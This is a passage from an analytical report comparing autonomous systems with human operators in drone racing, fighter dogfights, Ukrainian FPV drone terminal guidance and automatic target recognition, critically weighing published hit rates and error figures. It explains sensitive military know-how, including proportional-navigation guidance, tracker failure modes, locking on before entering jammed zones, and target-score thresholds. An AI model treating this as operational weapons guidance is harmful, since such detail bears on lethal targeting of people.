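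Indifference to risk gave Swift only a limited advantage. Its policy took no account of the opponent, so Swift flew for the fastest expected time whether it was ahead or behind. A human pilot with a clear lead could slow down to avoid a crash. Of Swift's ten losses, four followed a collision with a gate, four followed a collision with the opponent, and two occurred because Swift was slower.

### The Abu Dhabi races

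Swift's own engineers had organised its races in a space with a motion-capture system. In April 2025 the Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League held a competition in which the organisers supplied the drones, chose the track and allowed no external positioning at any stage. Each drone had one forward-facing camera and an inertial sensor. The course was two laps through 11 gates, and the best software teams raced the best human pilots in a knockout tournament.

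MAVLab, a team from Delft University of Technology, won. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026), the team members' account of their system, describes this as the first victory for software over people in an independently organised drone race. Seven of the eight heats went as follows.

| Round | Software | Human pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter-final | MAVLab, 17.18 s | Vicent, no time |
| Quarter-final | KAIST, no time | Killian, 24.07 s |
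| Quarter-final | Fly for Future, no time | Yuki, 23.06 s |
| Semi-final | PlatonAir, no time | Yuki, 20.74 s |
| Semi-final | MAVLab, 16.59 s | Killian, no time |
| Runner-up race | PlatonAir, 19.14 s | Killian, 19.71 s |
| Final | MAVLab, no time | Yuki, no time |

Software won four of these seven heats, and MAVLab won three of the four. Both sides recorded a time in only one heat. MAVLab's two times are about three seconds faster than the best human time, but a pilot whose opponent has already crashed has no reason to hurry, so the human times may understate what the pilots could do. Neither drone has a time in the final, which the drone that got further presumably won. The press, including Kumar in *AI drone beats human pilot*, also reported the result as a win for the machine.

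The victory was the work of one very good system and does not represent racing software in general. MAVLab's drone reached 28.2 metres per second, or about 100 kilometres an hour. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) describes another entrant, which reached 43 kilometres an hour in the main time trial and still finished on the podium in several events.

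MAVLab's system has the same main parts as Swift, but closes the gap between simulator and reality differently. The team had no external cameras to record the drone's true path. Instead, they randomly varied the simulated drone's properties during training, including its drag and motor strength, often by 40 or 50 per cent. A policy that can fly all these variations has a good chance of flying the real drone. The policy is a tiny neural network that sends commands directly to the motors 500 times a second. To correct for small shifts in the camera's angle after a crash or repair, the software compared where the gates appeared in recorded images with where they should have appeared.

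The team trained several policies that balanced speed and safety differently. The most reliable took about 23 seconds to fly the course and completed 88 per cent of 43 flights. Another took about 17 seconds and completed five of seven flights. An autonomous drone's tolerance of risk is therefore partly a design choice. Bahnam and colleagues chose their fastest policy for the later heats.

People regained the title in January 2026, when MinChan Kim, a South Korean world champion, beat a drone from the Technology Innovation Institute, an Abu Dhabi research centre, 5–4 in a best-of-nine final. The drone had set the fastest lap of the competition, at 12.03 seconds, according to the organisers' release on Business Wire, *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight*. The final stood at 4–4 when the drone struck a gate in the last heat and couldn't recover. Dajani (2026), in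 *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*, writes that Kim often let the machine lead in the early heats, flew cleanly behind it and profited from its crashes. The 5–4 score is no evidence that either side was better, but it does suggest that the competitor with the fastest lap doesn't necessarily have the best chance of winning.

### Where the pilots kept an advantage

Kaufmann and colleagues had identified two weaknesses in Swift, both in situations that human pilots could handle. Its perception system relied on the track looking as it had in training, so a change in lighting could make it fail, and it had not been trained to keep flying after a crash.

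Later engineers have reduced the first weakness. MAVLab trained its gate detector on 3,500 artificial images and 500 real ones, with random changes in colour, brightness and blur. On one flight, the drone completed the course although interference had corrupted half of its images. But Aaesha Al Shehhi, a researcher at the Technology Innovation Institute, told Dajani after the 2026 final that lighting absent from a drone's training can still affect its camera. She said the main difference between the drones and Kim was recovery, as he "fell, and he was able to recover". The machines had made little visible progress at recovering since Swift.

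Unfamiliar conditions remain a problem too. MAVLab's system needs a map of the gates and relies on their rectangular shape, whereas people adapt to new shapes without training, as Bahnam and colleagues concede. Some researchers hope a single neural network that turns images directly into commands will be more flexible. According to *SkyDreamer* (2025), a paper on one such network, no method of this kind had yet reached champion level on a real drone.

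Other aircraft are another source of surprises. In 2025 MAVLab's drone could not detect its rivals, and in a four-drone race it flew into one that it was trying to lap. The same team won the multi-drone title in 2026, so software had also improved at flying among other drones, but it still failed easily. In a four-drone race that Dajani watched, two drones clipped gates almost immediately, a third spiralled off course and only one finished.

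### Real fighters

DARPA followed its simulated dogfights with real ones, using the X-62A, a modified F-16 that software can fly while safety pilots sit on board. In early flights the aircraft faced simulated enemies, and DARPA (2023) acknowledged that the results differed in some ways from the simulator's. In the autumn of 2023 it flew against F-16s with human pilots. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) calls these the first tests of their kind.

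The engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, according to AFRL's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. The tests began with defensive manoeuvres and progressed to nose-to-nose attacks, with the aircraft coming within about 2,000 feet of each other. AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* gives a speed of 1,200 miles an hour and reports that the safety pilots never had to take over. If that was the closing speed, the aircraft were little more than a second from collision. No public score appears to exist, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* describes safety as the focus of the tests. The tests are evidence that software can fly a close dogfight in a real jet without endangering the other pilot, but not that it flies one better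 than a person.

In 2025, the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German company Helsing tried a different kind of air combat, beyond visual range. Saab put Helsing's program, Centaur, into a Gripen E fighter. Helsing (2025) says that Centaur took control of the aircraft, manoeuvred and cued the pilot to fire. Felstead (2025) reports in *Saab achieves a first, flying a Gripen E with Helsing’s Centaur AI* that the opponent was a Gripen D flown by a person. Centaur could only cue the shot, so a person remained in the loop.

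Only the third of three tests had this human opponent. Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies with ‘Centaur’* (2025) says the first two took place "via a simulator", whereas Felstead counts all three as flights. Those two may have been real flights against simulated enemies. Saab's announcement, reproduced in ArcticToday's *Saab achieves AI milestone with Gripen E*, says the team varied the starting distance, speed and angle, and switched off the data from command and control. These are useful tests of robustness, but they come from the makers, who published no tally of wins in these announcements.

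An advantage of 180 milliseconds hardly matters at long range, where the crew has to interpret incomplete sensor data and decide when to fire and when to turn away. Comparing software with pilots at this would require published results for both in the same situations, because the races and gun fights could not measure it.

### What the contests leave out

A drone race mostly tests steering. The gates stay where the map puts them, and nobody hides them or builds false ones. The simulated dogfights had only one opponent, which fought back, but its position was always known, so there was no need to search for it. Neither side had missiles, wingmen or a reason to withdraw. Neither side had to tell an enemy from an airliner, which the crew of the *Vincennes* failed to do.

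Combat could also remove some of the software's advantages. Jamming and decoys would degrade the information it depends on, although jamming may hurt a remote pilot more by cutting the video link. Swift could lose ten races and still count as a success, but an air force that lost fighters at that rate would soon run out of them. Cheap attack drones, such as those in Ukraine, are by contrast meant to crash into their targets, and a racing drone's skills are useful to them mainly in the last seconds of the dive.

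## Hitting a target that a person has chosen

Most attack drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine are cheap first-person-view (FPV) drones similar to racing quadcopters. A pilot flies each one by hand into a vehicle, a trench or a doorway, where its charge explodes. According to the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, Russia built around two million FPV drones in 2025 and Ukraine closer to three million. Some have terminal guidance, which steers them onto a target the pilot has already selected, so these are semi-autonomous under the American definition.

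### From the pilot's mark to the impact

Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, interviewed officers and manufacturers for *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which CSIS published in March 2025. Manufacturers told her that VGI-9 was among the most widely used drone guidance systems. The pilot first enters a PIN, which prevents the Russians from using the targeting function if they capture the drone. He then flies the drone manually towards the target area, watching live video and the signal strength. If jamming increases, he can switch on a cruise control that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area.

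Near the target, the pilot searches the picture, checks what he has found and activates the lock. From then on, the software flies the drone. If the radio link survives, he can still nudge the drone with one stick, for example towards a tank's thinner armour.

Bondar also saw a demonstration by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company whose $50 to $100 module consists of a camera and a small computer. When the pilot flipped a switch, a red square appeared around a moving truck. One algorithm followed the truck through the video while a neural network kept redrawing its outline, and a second algorithm controlled the flight.

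The simplest trackers store the patch of image inside the square and search each new frame for the patch that resembles it most. The position of that patch gives the direction to the target. A drone that always pointed straight at a moving truck would end up chasing it from behind, so a guidance system does better to aim ahead. *Proportional navigation*, a rule that guided missiles have used for decades, does this without an estimate of the target's speed. If the direction to the target rotates at a rate $\dot\lambda$, the drone turns its own path at

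$$\dot\gamma = N\dot\lambda$$

where $N$ is a constant, usually between 3 and 5. Once the direction to the target stops rotating while the distance keeps shrinking, the two are on a collision course and the drone can fly straight on.

All of this happens on board the drone, so jamming the radio no longer stops the attack. Bondar's interviewees told her portable Russian jammers protect valuable equipment within a radius of 200 to 300 metres. A drone flying at 20 metres per second takes 15 seconds to cross 300 metres, and an ordinary FPV drone would get no commands during that time. A pilot who locks on from 500 metres has finished his part before the drone enters the jammed zone.

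Terminal guidance also helps where nobody is jamming. *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) is a former Slovak officer's account of six months on a Ukrainian drone team. Drones near the ground often lost their link because a building or hill blocked the signal. Pilots sometimes climbed, pointed the drone at the target and hoped that inertia would carry it there. CSIS also reports signal delays of two to three seconds, during which a vehicle at 36 kilometres an hour moves 20 to 30 metres. Delays that long presumably occur only on poor or relayed links, but no pilot could hit a swerving truck with them.

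Individual pilots confirm that the guidance can determine whether a drone hits its target. *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, a Reuters report from almost four years into the war, quotes a pilot with the call sign Mex as saying of a tank he had hit, "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it." CEPA, another Washington think tank, describes a strike on a vehicle about 20 kilometres from the launch site. The link was patchy, but the lock held until the drone dived.

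### How a tracker loses its target

A tracker follows a pattern in an image, so it is likely to fail when the pattern is small, hidden or similar to its surroundings. If a camera 640 pixels wide has a field of view of 100 degrees, its picture covers nearly 1,200 metres from side to side at a distance of 500 metres. A vehicle 6 metres long then takes up about three pixels, too few for even a person to recognise it. At 100 metres, it takes up about 16. A better camera, with 1,920 pixels and a field of view of 50 degrees, would show the same vehicle about 25 pixels long at 500 metres. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) cites a Ukrainian manufacturer who said in May 2025 that FPV cameras couldn't recognise targets at 500 metres.

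The background affects terminal guidance as much as the target's size does. Michael, a commander from the Typhoon unit of Ukraine's National Guard, tried the feature "a couple of times" and called the results "quite inconclusive". The software could lock on only when the target stood out clearly from its background. Euromaidan Press's *Forbes: Ukrainian AI drones claim 80% hit rate—yet human pilots remain superior*, which summarises an article by the technology journalist David Hambling, adds that the software had trouble following soldiers among trees. Michael found summer especially difficult. He expected the feature to be most useful against cars, motorcycles and small groups of infantry on roads, where there is less to confuse them with.

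A tracker can also slide off its target gradually. The target's image grows and changes shape as the drone approaches, so the software has to keep updating its stored pattern, and each update may take in a little of the background. If these errors accumulate, the square drifts from the vehicle onto a bush or a shadow, and the drone follows it there. Something similar may have happened to a Russian Lancet-3, a larger attack drone. The Institute for the Study of War describes footage from January 2024 in which the drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Hambling thought that the Russians had since solved the problem, and reported that they used the lock in about a third of Lancet attacks.

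Smoke or a wall may hide the target altogether. The software can then predict where a truck should reappear if it keeps its speed and direction, but the driver may have seen the drone and braked.

Locking on early helps a drone avoid jamming, but it also gives the tracker more time to fail in these ways. If the tracker had a constant 1 per cent chance of losing the target each second, a drone flying at 20 metres per second would keep its lock 86 per cent of the time over 300 metres, 78 per cent over 500 metres and about 60 per cent over a kilometre. In practice, the risk is probably highest at the start, when the target is only a few pixels wide. But a pilot who waits for a clearer picture may lose the link before he can lock on.

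### Where the published hit rates come from

The most influential figures come from Bondar's CSIS report, which says that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone strikes from around 10 to 20 per cent to around 70 to 80 per cent. Bondar writes that several people from different Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed that the figures were correct, but she didn't count strikes or run a trial. These people know the weapons well, but companies that sell guidance systems benefit if the second figure is high. The sources also work together in the same small industry, so their agreement can't replace a measurement.

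The size of the improvement also depends on the pilot. Operators at the front told Bondar that missions with cheap FPV drones usually had a success rate of 10 to 15 per cent, while highly skilled pilots reached 30 to 50 per cent. If software really succeeds 70 to 80 per cent of the time, it does at least 3.5 times as well as the 10 to 20 per cent in the headline comparison, but only 1.4 to 2.7 times as well as a highly skilled pilot.

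Bondar also writes that one or two guided drones often did the work of eight or nine. This may be the same estimate in another form rather than separate evidence. If each drone has a chance $p$ of hitting, the average number needed for one hit is $1/p$, which is about eight at 12 per cent and 1.3 at 75 per cent.

Max Makarchuk, who ran the AI work at Brave1, the Ukrainian government's programme for new defence technology, had given similar figures earlier. In The Star's *Ukraine rushes to create AI-enabled war drones* (2024), a Reuters story from that July, he said that most FPV units hit their targets 30 to 50 per cent of the time and that this rate was falling. For new pilots, he said, it could be as low as 10 per cent. He predicted that AI-operated drones might reach around 80 per cent, which the developers Hambling covered later claimed to have achieved. The Christian Science Monitor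 repeated Makarchuk's figures and named jamming as the main problem.

Michael disputed that this was better than people could do. According to Euromaidan Press, he said that "a skilled pilot with a good technical setup" could reach the same level. The headline called human pilots "superior", which overstates what he said, and he gave an opinion rather than a count. But he had no guidance system to sell. His view is also compatible with the others if they meant average pilots with bad links and he meant good pilots with good ones.

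The claim of a fourfold gain is still repeated, although the conditions in which it arose have changed. In 2026 UNITED24 Media relayed a report by Forces News, a British military outlet, that AI-assisted targeting could make even inexperienced operators up to four times more effective. That version is more careful about whom the software helps. Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* had gone much further in 2025, suggesting that if half of Ukraine's drones had AI guidance, killing power would "easily" rise twelvefold. If half of a fleet becomes four times as likely to hit and the other half stays the same, the whole fleet makes two and a half times as many hits. For a twelvefold rise, the fleet would also have to be almost five times as large.

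Beginners gain the most because the software replaces the skill that takes longest to learn. According to Jajcay, the basic course for Ukrainian drone pilots took about five weeks, and training a highly proficient pilot could take months. CSIS reports that soldiers learned to use the autonomous functions in half an hour to a day.

A hit by software may also do less damage than a hit by an expert, and a comparison that only counts hits leaves this out. Bondar's interviewees spoke of a "reasonable impact radius", meaning that the drone would probably strike the tank but not necessarily where it would do much damage. A good pilot may aim for the thin armour at the back of the turret.

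### Reaching the area, keeping the link and steering

An FPV drone has to reach the area, keep its radio link through the last stretch and steer onto the target. If $a$ is the share of launched drones that get close enough for the pilot to mark a target, $k$ the share of those that keep the link until impact, and $s$ the share of the remainder that the pilot steers onto the target, the hit rate per launch is

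$$H_{\text{manual}} = a \times k \times s$$

With terminal guidance, a drone no longer needs the link after the lock. If the software then hits with probability $t$, the hit rate becomes

$$H_{\text{guided}} = a \times t$$

Suppose that half of all drones reach the area, half of those keep the link, and pilots hit the target with 60 per cent of the drones still linked. Pilots would then hit with 15 per cent of all drones. Software that hits 80 per cent of the targets it locks onto would raise this to 40 per cent, an excellent result for a $100 module. Even software that never missed couldn't raise it above 50 per cent, because half of the drones are lost before anyone can switch it on.

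The example is realistic, because Hambling reported that jamming alone brought down at least half of all FPV drones before they reached their targets. Some of those would have been close enough to lock on, and guidance might have saved them. But a Ukrainian chief executive cited by the Institute for the Study of War complained in 2024 that the Russians had placed jammers along the front line rather than near the targets, so drones struggled to keep a connection from launch. Cruise control may carry a drone across a jammed strip, but terminal guidance can't help until the pilot has a target to mark. An overall rate of 70 to 80 per cent is therefore impossible wherever jamming or faults remove half of the drones early. Either the guided drones flew in much easier conditions, or their figure covers only drones that reached the area, while the 10 to 20 per cent for manual flight covers all launches.

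Jajcay's records show how much the choice can matter within a single team. In 43 per cent of its sorties, the drone reached the right target, hit it and exploded. In about another 10 per cent, it hit the target but did not explode. Enemy jamming brought down 31 per cent, Ukrainian jamming about 3 per cent, and interference from other drones at least 3 per cent. The team also declined some missions that commanders requested, because of weather, technical faults or jamming. If these count as failures, the success rate falls to between 20 and 30 per cent. The other rates in the table are calculated from these figures, assuming that no sortie appears under two causes of failure.

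| What counts as an attempt | Hits that exploded | All hits, including duds |
|---|---|---|
| Every mission requested | 20–30% | 25–37% |
| Every sortie flown | 43% | 53% |
| Every sortie not lost to jamming or interference | 68% | 84% |

The same pilots with the same drones therefore have a hit rate of 20 per cent or 84 per cent, depending on how it is calculated. The higher figure is slightly better than the usual claim for AI guidance, although the pilots flew by hand. But it overstates their accuracy, because most of their sorties were against targets that another weapon had already struck, and many of those targets probably couldn't move. The figures also exclude the quarter of drones that couldn't take off because of a fault.

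They also allow a rough estimate of what terminal guidance could have added. If software had rescued every drone lost to jamming, and all of those had hit their targets with the usual share of duds, the team's success rate per sortie would have risen from 43 to about 68 per cent. If only half of the jammed drones had been close enough to lock on, it would have risen to 56 per cent. Perfect software would therefore have multiplied this team's success rate by between 1.3 and 1.6. A tracker that sometimes failed would have added less, though guidance might also have prevented some of the team's ordinary misses.

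National totals can't show how often drones hit their chosen targets. In Censor.NET's *At this stage of war, drones account for about 60% of all strikes*, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, reported more than 304,000 drone missions in one November and about 81,500 targets struck or destroyed. Dividing targets by missions gives 27 per cent, but many of those missions must have been for reconnaissance, and several drones may have attacked the same target.

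Drones can also resist jamming without guidance. From mid-2024, Russian forces used drones that trail an optical fibre back to the pilot, a link that radio jammers can't affect. Ukraine has since done the same. The fibre keeps the pilot in control until impact, but it can snag and makes the drone harder to fly. When Jajcay wrote, 10 kilometres of fibre roughly doubled the drone's price. In April 2026 Ukraine also tested FPV drones from eight makers that were meant to resist jamming. According to Ukrinform's *New-generation Ukrainian FPV drones tested at proving ground*, they flew up to 25 kilometres and struck targets under several types of electronic interference.

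Much of terminal guidance's advantage over human pilots thus comes from not needing a radio link. An army choosing between weapons can ignore this distinction, since a remote pilot without a link is useless. But testing whether software steers better than people requires comparing it with pilots who have a fibre-optic cable or a clear signal, and none of the published figures come from such a comparison.

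### The Brave1 trial of September 2026

Ukraine has run one large test with published rules. *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones with AI guidance*, from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, reports that seven companies entered multirotor drones larger than 10 inches that could carry at least 2 kilograms. Each drone had to fly 2 kilometres, find and lock onto a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. Companies had up to three attempts and needed two hits to pass. Six passed, and the ministry recommended their products for purchase. LB.ua's news report *У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі* (2026) calls it the first test of the technology on this scale with a single scenario.

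Because the rules fix the denominator, this is better evidence than an estimate from an interview. But three attempts are very few. If a system hits with probability $p$ on each attempt, independently of the others, its chance of passing is the chance of exactly two hits plus the chance of three:

$$P(\text{pass}) = 3p^2(1-p) + p^3 = 3p^2 - 2p^3$$

| True hit rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 30% | 22% |
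| 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 78% |
| 80% | 90% |
| 90% | 97% |

A system that misses half the time has an even chance of being recommended, so passing the test once is weak evidence that a system hits its target 70 or 80 per cent of the time.

The seven results together are more informative. If all the systems had a true hit rate of 50 per cent, six or more would pass only about 6 per cent of the time. That rises to about half the time at a hit rate of 70 per cent, and 84 per cent of the time at 80 per cent. The typical system therefore probably hit more than half the time under the test conditions. The ministry announced no individual scores, but the rules limit what they could have been. If every company used all three attempts, the six that passed scored between 12 and 18 hits in total and the seventh scored at most one, so between 57 and 90 per cent of the attempts succeeded. That range includes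 the 70 to 80 per cent in the CSIS report, but also much lower rates.

Such rates would apply only to the last part of the mission, under conditions that the ministry described in outline. It didn't mention jamming, smoke or camouflage, or say how fast the vehicle was moving. No human pilots flew the same course. If Michael is right that a skilled pilot with good equipment can hit 80 per cent of the time, such a pilot would have had a 90 per cent chance of passing too. A more useful trial would give pilots and software the same targets in random order, switch jammers on for half of the flights and count every launch. It would need about 300 attempts each by pilots and software to distinguish a hit rate of 70 per cent from one of 80 per cent with reasonable confidence.

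### Autonomy in use by late 2026

The trial does show progress since mid-2025. In June of that year, the Institute for the Study of War concluded that neither army had used AI drones at scale. The manufacturer who complained about cameras at 500 metres had tested machine vision for nearly two years and still called it "raw". He said that terminal guidance usually worked on longer-range fixed-wing drones, but that units had trouble getting quadcopters close enough to a target, and that quadcopters were bad at homing in on moving targets. Fifteen months later, six Ukrainian companies hit a moving vehicle with multirotor drones after locking on from at least 500 metres, though they may have used better cameras and computers than front-line units can afford.

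Use at the front has also grown, but it is unclear by how much. According to Breaking Defense, Ukraine ordered nearly two million drones in 2024, of which only about 10,000 definitely had AI guidance. Bondar estimated that the armed forces wanted it on at least half of the drones they bought in 2025. In September 2026 the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine announced that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the beginning of the year and that units were using more than 70 systems with AI or machine vision to strike targets. It gave no starting number, and a tenfold rise could bring the share of all strikes to 5 per cent or 50 per cent, depending on whether it started at 0.5 or 5 per cent. LB.ua adds that more than 200 Ukrainian companies made AI drones and that soldiers could order 46 AI products through a government marketplace, although these numbers don't measure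 how well the products work.

Lock-on is also becoming common in drones that hunt other drones. RBC-Ukraine reports that interceptors sent against Shaheds, the long-range attack drones that Russia fires at Ukrainian cities, increasingly steer themselves after the operator has marked the target. An aircraft against an empty sky is easier to track than a soldier under trees. OECD's *Ukraine Deploys AI-Powered Autonomous Drones to Intercept Russian Shahed UAVs* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident database, says one system automates 95 per cent of the interception. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what the other 5 per cent involves, because a person's approval might take only a second of a ten-minute flight and still be the most important step.

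Software has begun to take over the search as well. In the Radio Svoboda report *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* ("Found it, hit it, and now without an operator", October 2026), Kuzakov and Martyshchenko quote a soldier who says the AI can see a target from a kilometre away and put a square around it when the pilot may not see it at all. Coordination between drones is less advanced. Euromaidan Press reports that drones have flown more than a hundred missions with software from the company Swarmer that lets a group of them decide which strikes first, but that swarms have proved much harder to build than their developers expected.

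Ukrainian officials maintain that a person still decides on every strike, but some claim that Russia has gone further. In its 2025 report, the Institute for the Study of War relayed a Ukrainian specialist's account of Russian drones that flew in groups of up to six and reportedly chose targets and attacked without an operator's approval. Bondar later concluded that Russia had probably used a fully autonomous system in combat, according to The AI Policy Podcast, which interviewed her in 2026. If so, that system would be an autonomous weapon in the strict sense, but neither claim includes a hit rate.

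The longer a drone flies without a link, the more decisions its software has to make. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, a Ukrainian expert describes an intermediate arrangement in which the operator guides the drone to the right area and the drone looks for the target itself if it then loses contact. He expected operators to remain necessary for years. He warned that a drone flying 200 kilometres alone might make a mistake on the way and endanger friendly troops or civilians.

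## Telling the right target from the wrong one

A tracker can follow a patch of pixels without identifying it as a tank or a bus. A drone that looks for its own target has to tell the difference, and so does a program that searches satellite pictures for an analyst. Both rely on *automatic target recognition*, software that finds military objects in sensor data and sorts them into classes. In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026) calls the versions of the 1980s and 1990s brittle because weather, lighting and terrain easily disrupted them. She used to direct analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which interprets satellite images for the American government, and she considers the current technology mature.

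### From training images to a class score

Modern recognition software learns from examples. People collect images, draw a box around each object and give it a label such as "tank" or "truck". A training program then repeatedly adjusts a neural network so that the labels it predicts move closer to the human ones. Pierson writes that negative examples, which show things that aren't targets, often matter as much as positive ones. A network that has seen many tanks but no combine harvesters may well give a harvester a high score as a tank.

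Finding an object and identifying it are separate tasks. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-step design for radar images that Lincoln Laboratory, a military research centre at MIT, proposed in 1993. The software first discards the parts of the scene that obviously contain no target. It then examines the remaining patches more closely to separate targets from clutter, such as a rock that reflects radar strongly. Finally, a classifier decides what kind of object each surviving patch contains. If each step correctly handled 95 per cent of the real targets that reached it, the whole system would get only about 86 per cent of them right, since $0.95^3 \approx 0.86$. A test that starts with pictures already cropped around a vehicle measures only the last step.

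Many newer detectors for ordinary cameras do all of this with a single network, which draws boxes and gives each box a score for every class. One common formula turns the network's raw outputs $z_1, z_2, \ldots$ into scores that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the raw outputs are 2 for "tank", 1 for "truck" and 0 for "tractor", the scores are 67, 24 and 9 per cent. These scores only compare the classes on the list, although they look like probabilities. A bus would also get three scores that add up to 100 per cent, and its score for "tank" could be high, because "none of these" is not a possible answer unless the designers add it as a class.

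### Moving the threshold

The software marks an object as a tank if its score exceeds a threshold that the designers or users choose. The table again uses the road on which 20 of 1,000 passing vehicles are tanks. The middle threshold gives the earlier result of 18 correct marks and 49 false ones. The results for the low and high thresholds assume that the scores of tanks and of other vehicles follow two bell curves of equal width. The last row is for software that separates the two groups more clearly.

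| Setting | False positive rate | Tanks marked | Tanks missed | Other vehicles marked | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 10% | 19 | 1 | 98 | 16% |
| Middle threshold | 5% | 18 | 2 | 49 | 27% |
| High threshold | 0.5% | 12.7 | 7.3 | 4.9 | 72% |
| Better software | 0.5% | 18 | 2 | 4.9 | 79% |

Raising the threshold puts far fewer civilian vehicles on the list, but the software then misses seven tanks instead of two. Engineers have to improve the software itself to reach a false positive rate of 0.5 per cent and still find 90 per cent of the tanks. Even then, about one in five of the vehicles it marks is civilian, because tanks are so rare on this road.

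How high the threshold should be depends on the cost of each error. Suppose that attacking a non-target does harm $c$ and missing a real target does harm $m$. If an object is a target with probability $p$, the expected harm is $(1-p)c$ from firing and $pm$ from holding fire. Firing is the less harmful choice only if

$$p > \frac{c}{c+m}$$

If destroying a bus is nine times as bad as letting a tank pass, the weapon should fire only when the probability $p$ that the target is a tank is above 90 per cent. A program that draws an analyst's attention to a picture can use a much lower threshold, because a false alarm wastes only a few seconds of the analyst's time.

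This rule is safe only if about nine in ten objects with a score of 90 per cent really are targets. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental recognition program that fell far short of this. According to Defense One's article *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program did well in perfect conditions with data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle. When its operators switched to a sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly above, the program was right only about 25 per cent of the time, although it gave its answers a confidence of 90 per cent. If both figures apply to each object the program marked as a target, a weapon following the rule would have fired every time. Each shot would have done an expected harm of 6.75, against 0.25 for holding fire.

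Simpson blamed the training data. Air Force Times has since described the 25 per cent figure as the program's accuracy "in real conditions". That is misleading, because the failure followed a particular change of sensor and angle. No analyst seems to have looked at the same pictures, so the test gives no evidence that people would have done better. It does show that a high threshold offers little protection when images differ from those the software was trained on.

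### Machines against analysts

The best-known comparison of recognition software with people concerns Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video and has since become a targeting platform. Bloomberg published the results in 2024 in Katrina Manson's *AI Warfare Is Already Here*. According to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of her report, Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time in tests, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Air Force Times, which attributes the figures to the Pentagon, adds that Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility.

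On these figures, the software failed two and a half times as often as the analysts. But the figures appear to be shares of the objects present, which would leave out false positives. Suppose the pictures contained 100 vehicles and the software found 60. If it also marked 10 rocks and sheds as vehicles, 86 per cent of its marks would be right. If it marked 200, only 23 per cent would be right, but its score would still be 60 per cent. The analysts' score would leave out false positives too, and they may have made fewer or more than the software. Snow also hides objects from analysts, and neither account gives their score in bad weather, so it would be wrong to compare their 84 per cent with the software's 30 per cent in those conditions.

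Several later sources claim progress since these results. In March 2025 CSIS reported that the range of recognition software on Ukrainian drones had increased from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and to two kilometres in the best conditions. CSIS's figures don't show how often the software was right at one kilometre. Three months later, the Institute for the Study of War judged that drones with machine vision still couldn't distinguish targets without people. Pierson, in an essay arguing for wider adoption, mentions models that outperform people at detecting and classifying objects, but she gives no error rates in that passage.

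*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) publishes the results of a European test of how well free, publicly available detectors work on military footage. The researchers ran eight families of models on 3,316 video frames from military and test sites in France and Norway. Some of the footage was snowy or rainy, and trees partly hid the tanks, artillery, cars and people. Only members of the project had access to the footage, so the models couldn't have trained on it. The task was easier than real target recognition, because the software only had to distinguish people from vehicles, and a tank counted as the same class as a van.

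The best model came close to an *average precision* of 30 per cent, both from the air and from the ground. Testers calculate this measure by gradually lowering the threshold until the software has found as many objects as it can. At each step they record the share of its marks that are correct. They then average these shares over the whole range of objects, counting those it never finds as zero. A score of 30 per cent therefore doesn't mean that 70 per cent of the marks were wrong, and it isn't directly comparable with Maven's 60 per cent. Unlike the Maven figure, it takes false positives into account.

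All the models performed poorly on small objects seen from the air, as targets would be from an attack drone. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that developers still need to train on military images. Their result is strong evidence against putting a downloaded detector on a weapon without further training, but only weak evidence about the best military software, which is trained on such images. The study also included no human observers.

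Published false alarm rates are rare and can be hard to interpret. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026) cites a CSIS figure of 1.6 per cent for Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that detects drones by their sound. It isn't clear whether this means that 1.6 per cent of alarms are false, in which case an officer can trust nearly every one, or that 1.6 per cent of harmless sounds cause an alarm. In the second case, a station that hears 1,000 tractors and motorcycles for every 10 drones would raise 16 false alarms and at most 10 true ones.

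Recognition software has very probably improved since 2024, so the gap that Bloomberg reported may have closed. To establish that, testers would need to repeat the comparison, giving analysts and current software the same pictures for a stated time and counting both kinds of error. No such test is public, and Air Force Times still had to use the 2024 figures when it compared analysts with software in 2026.

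### How people misidentify targets

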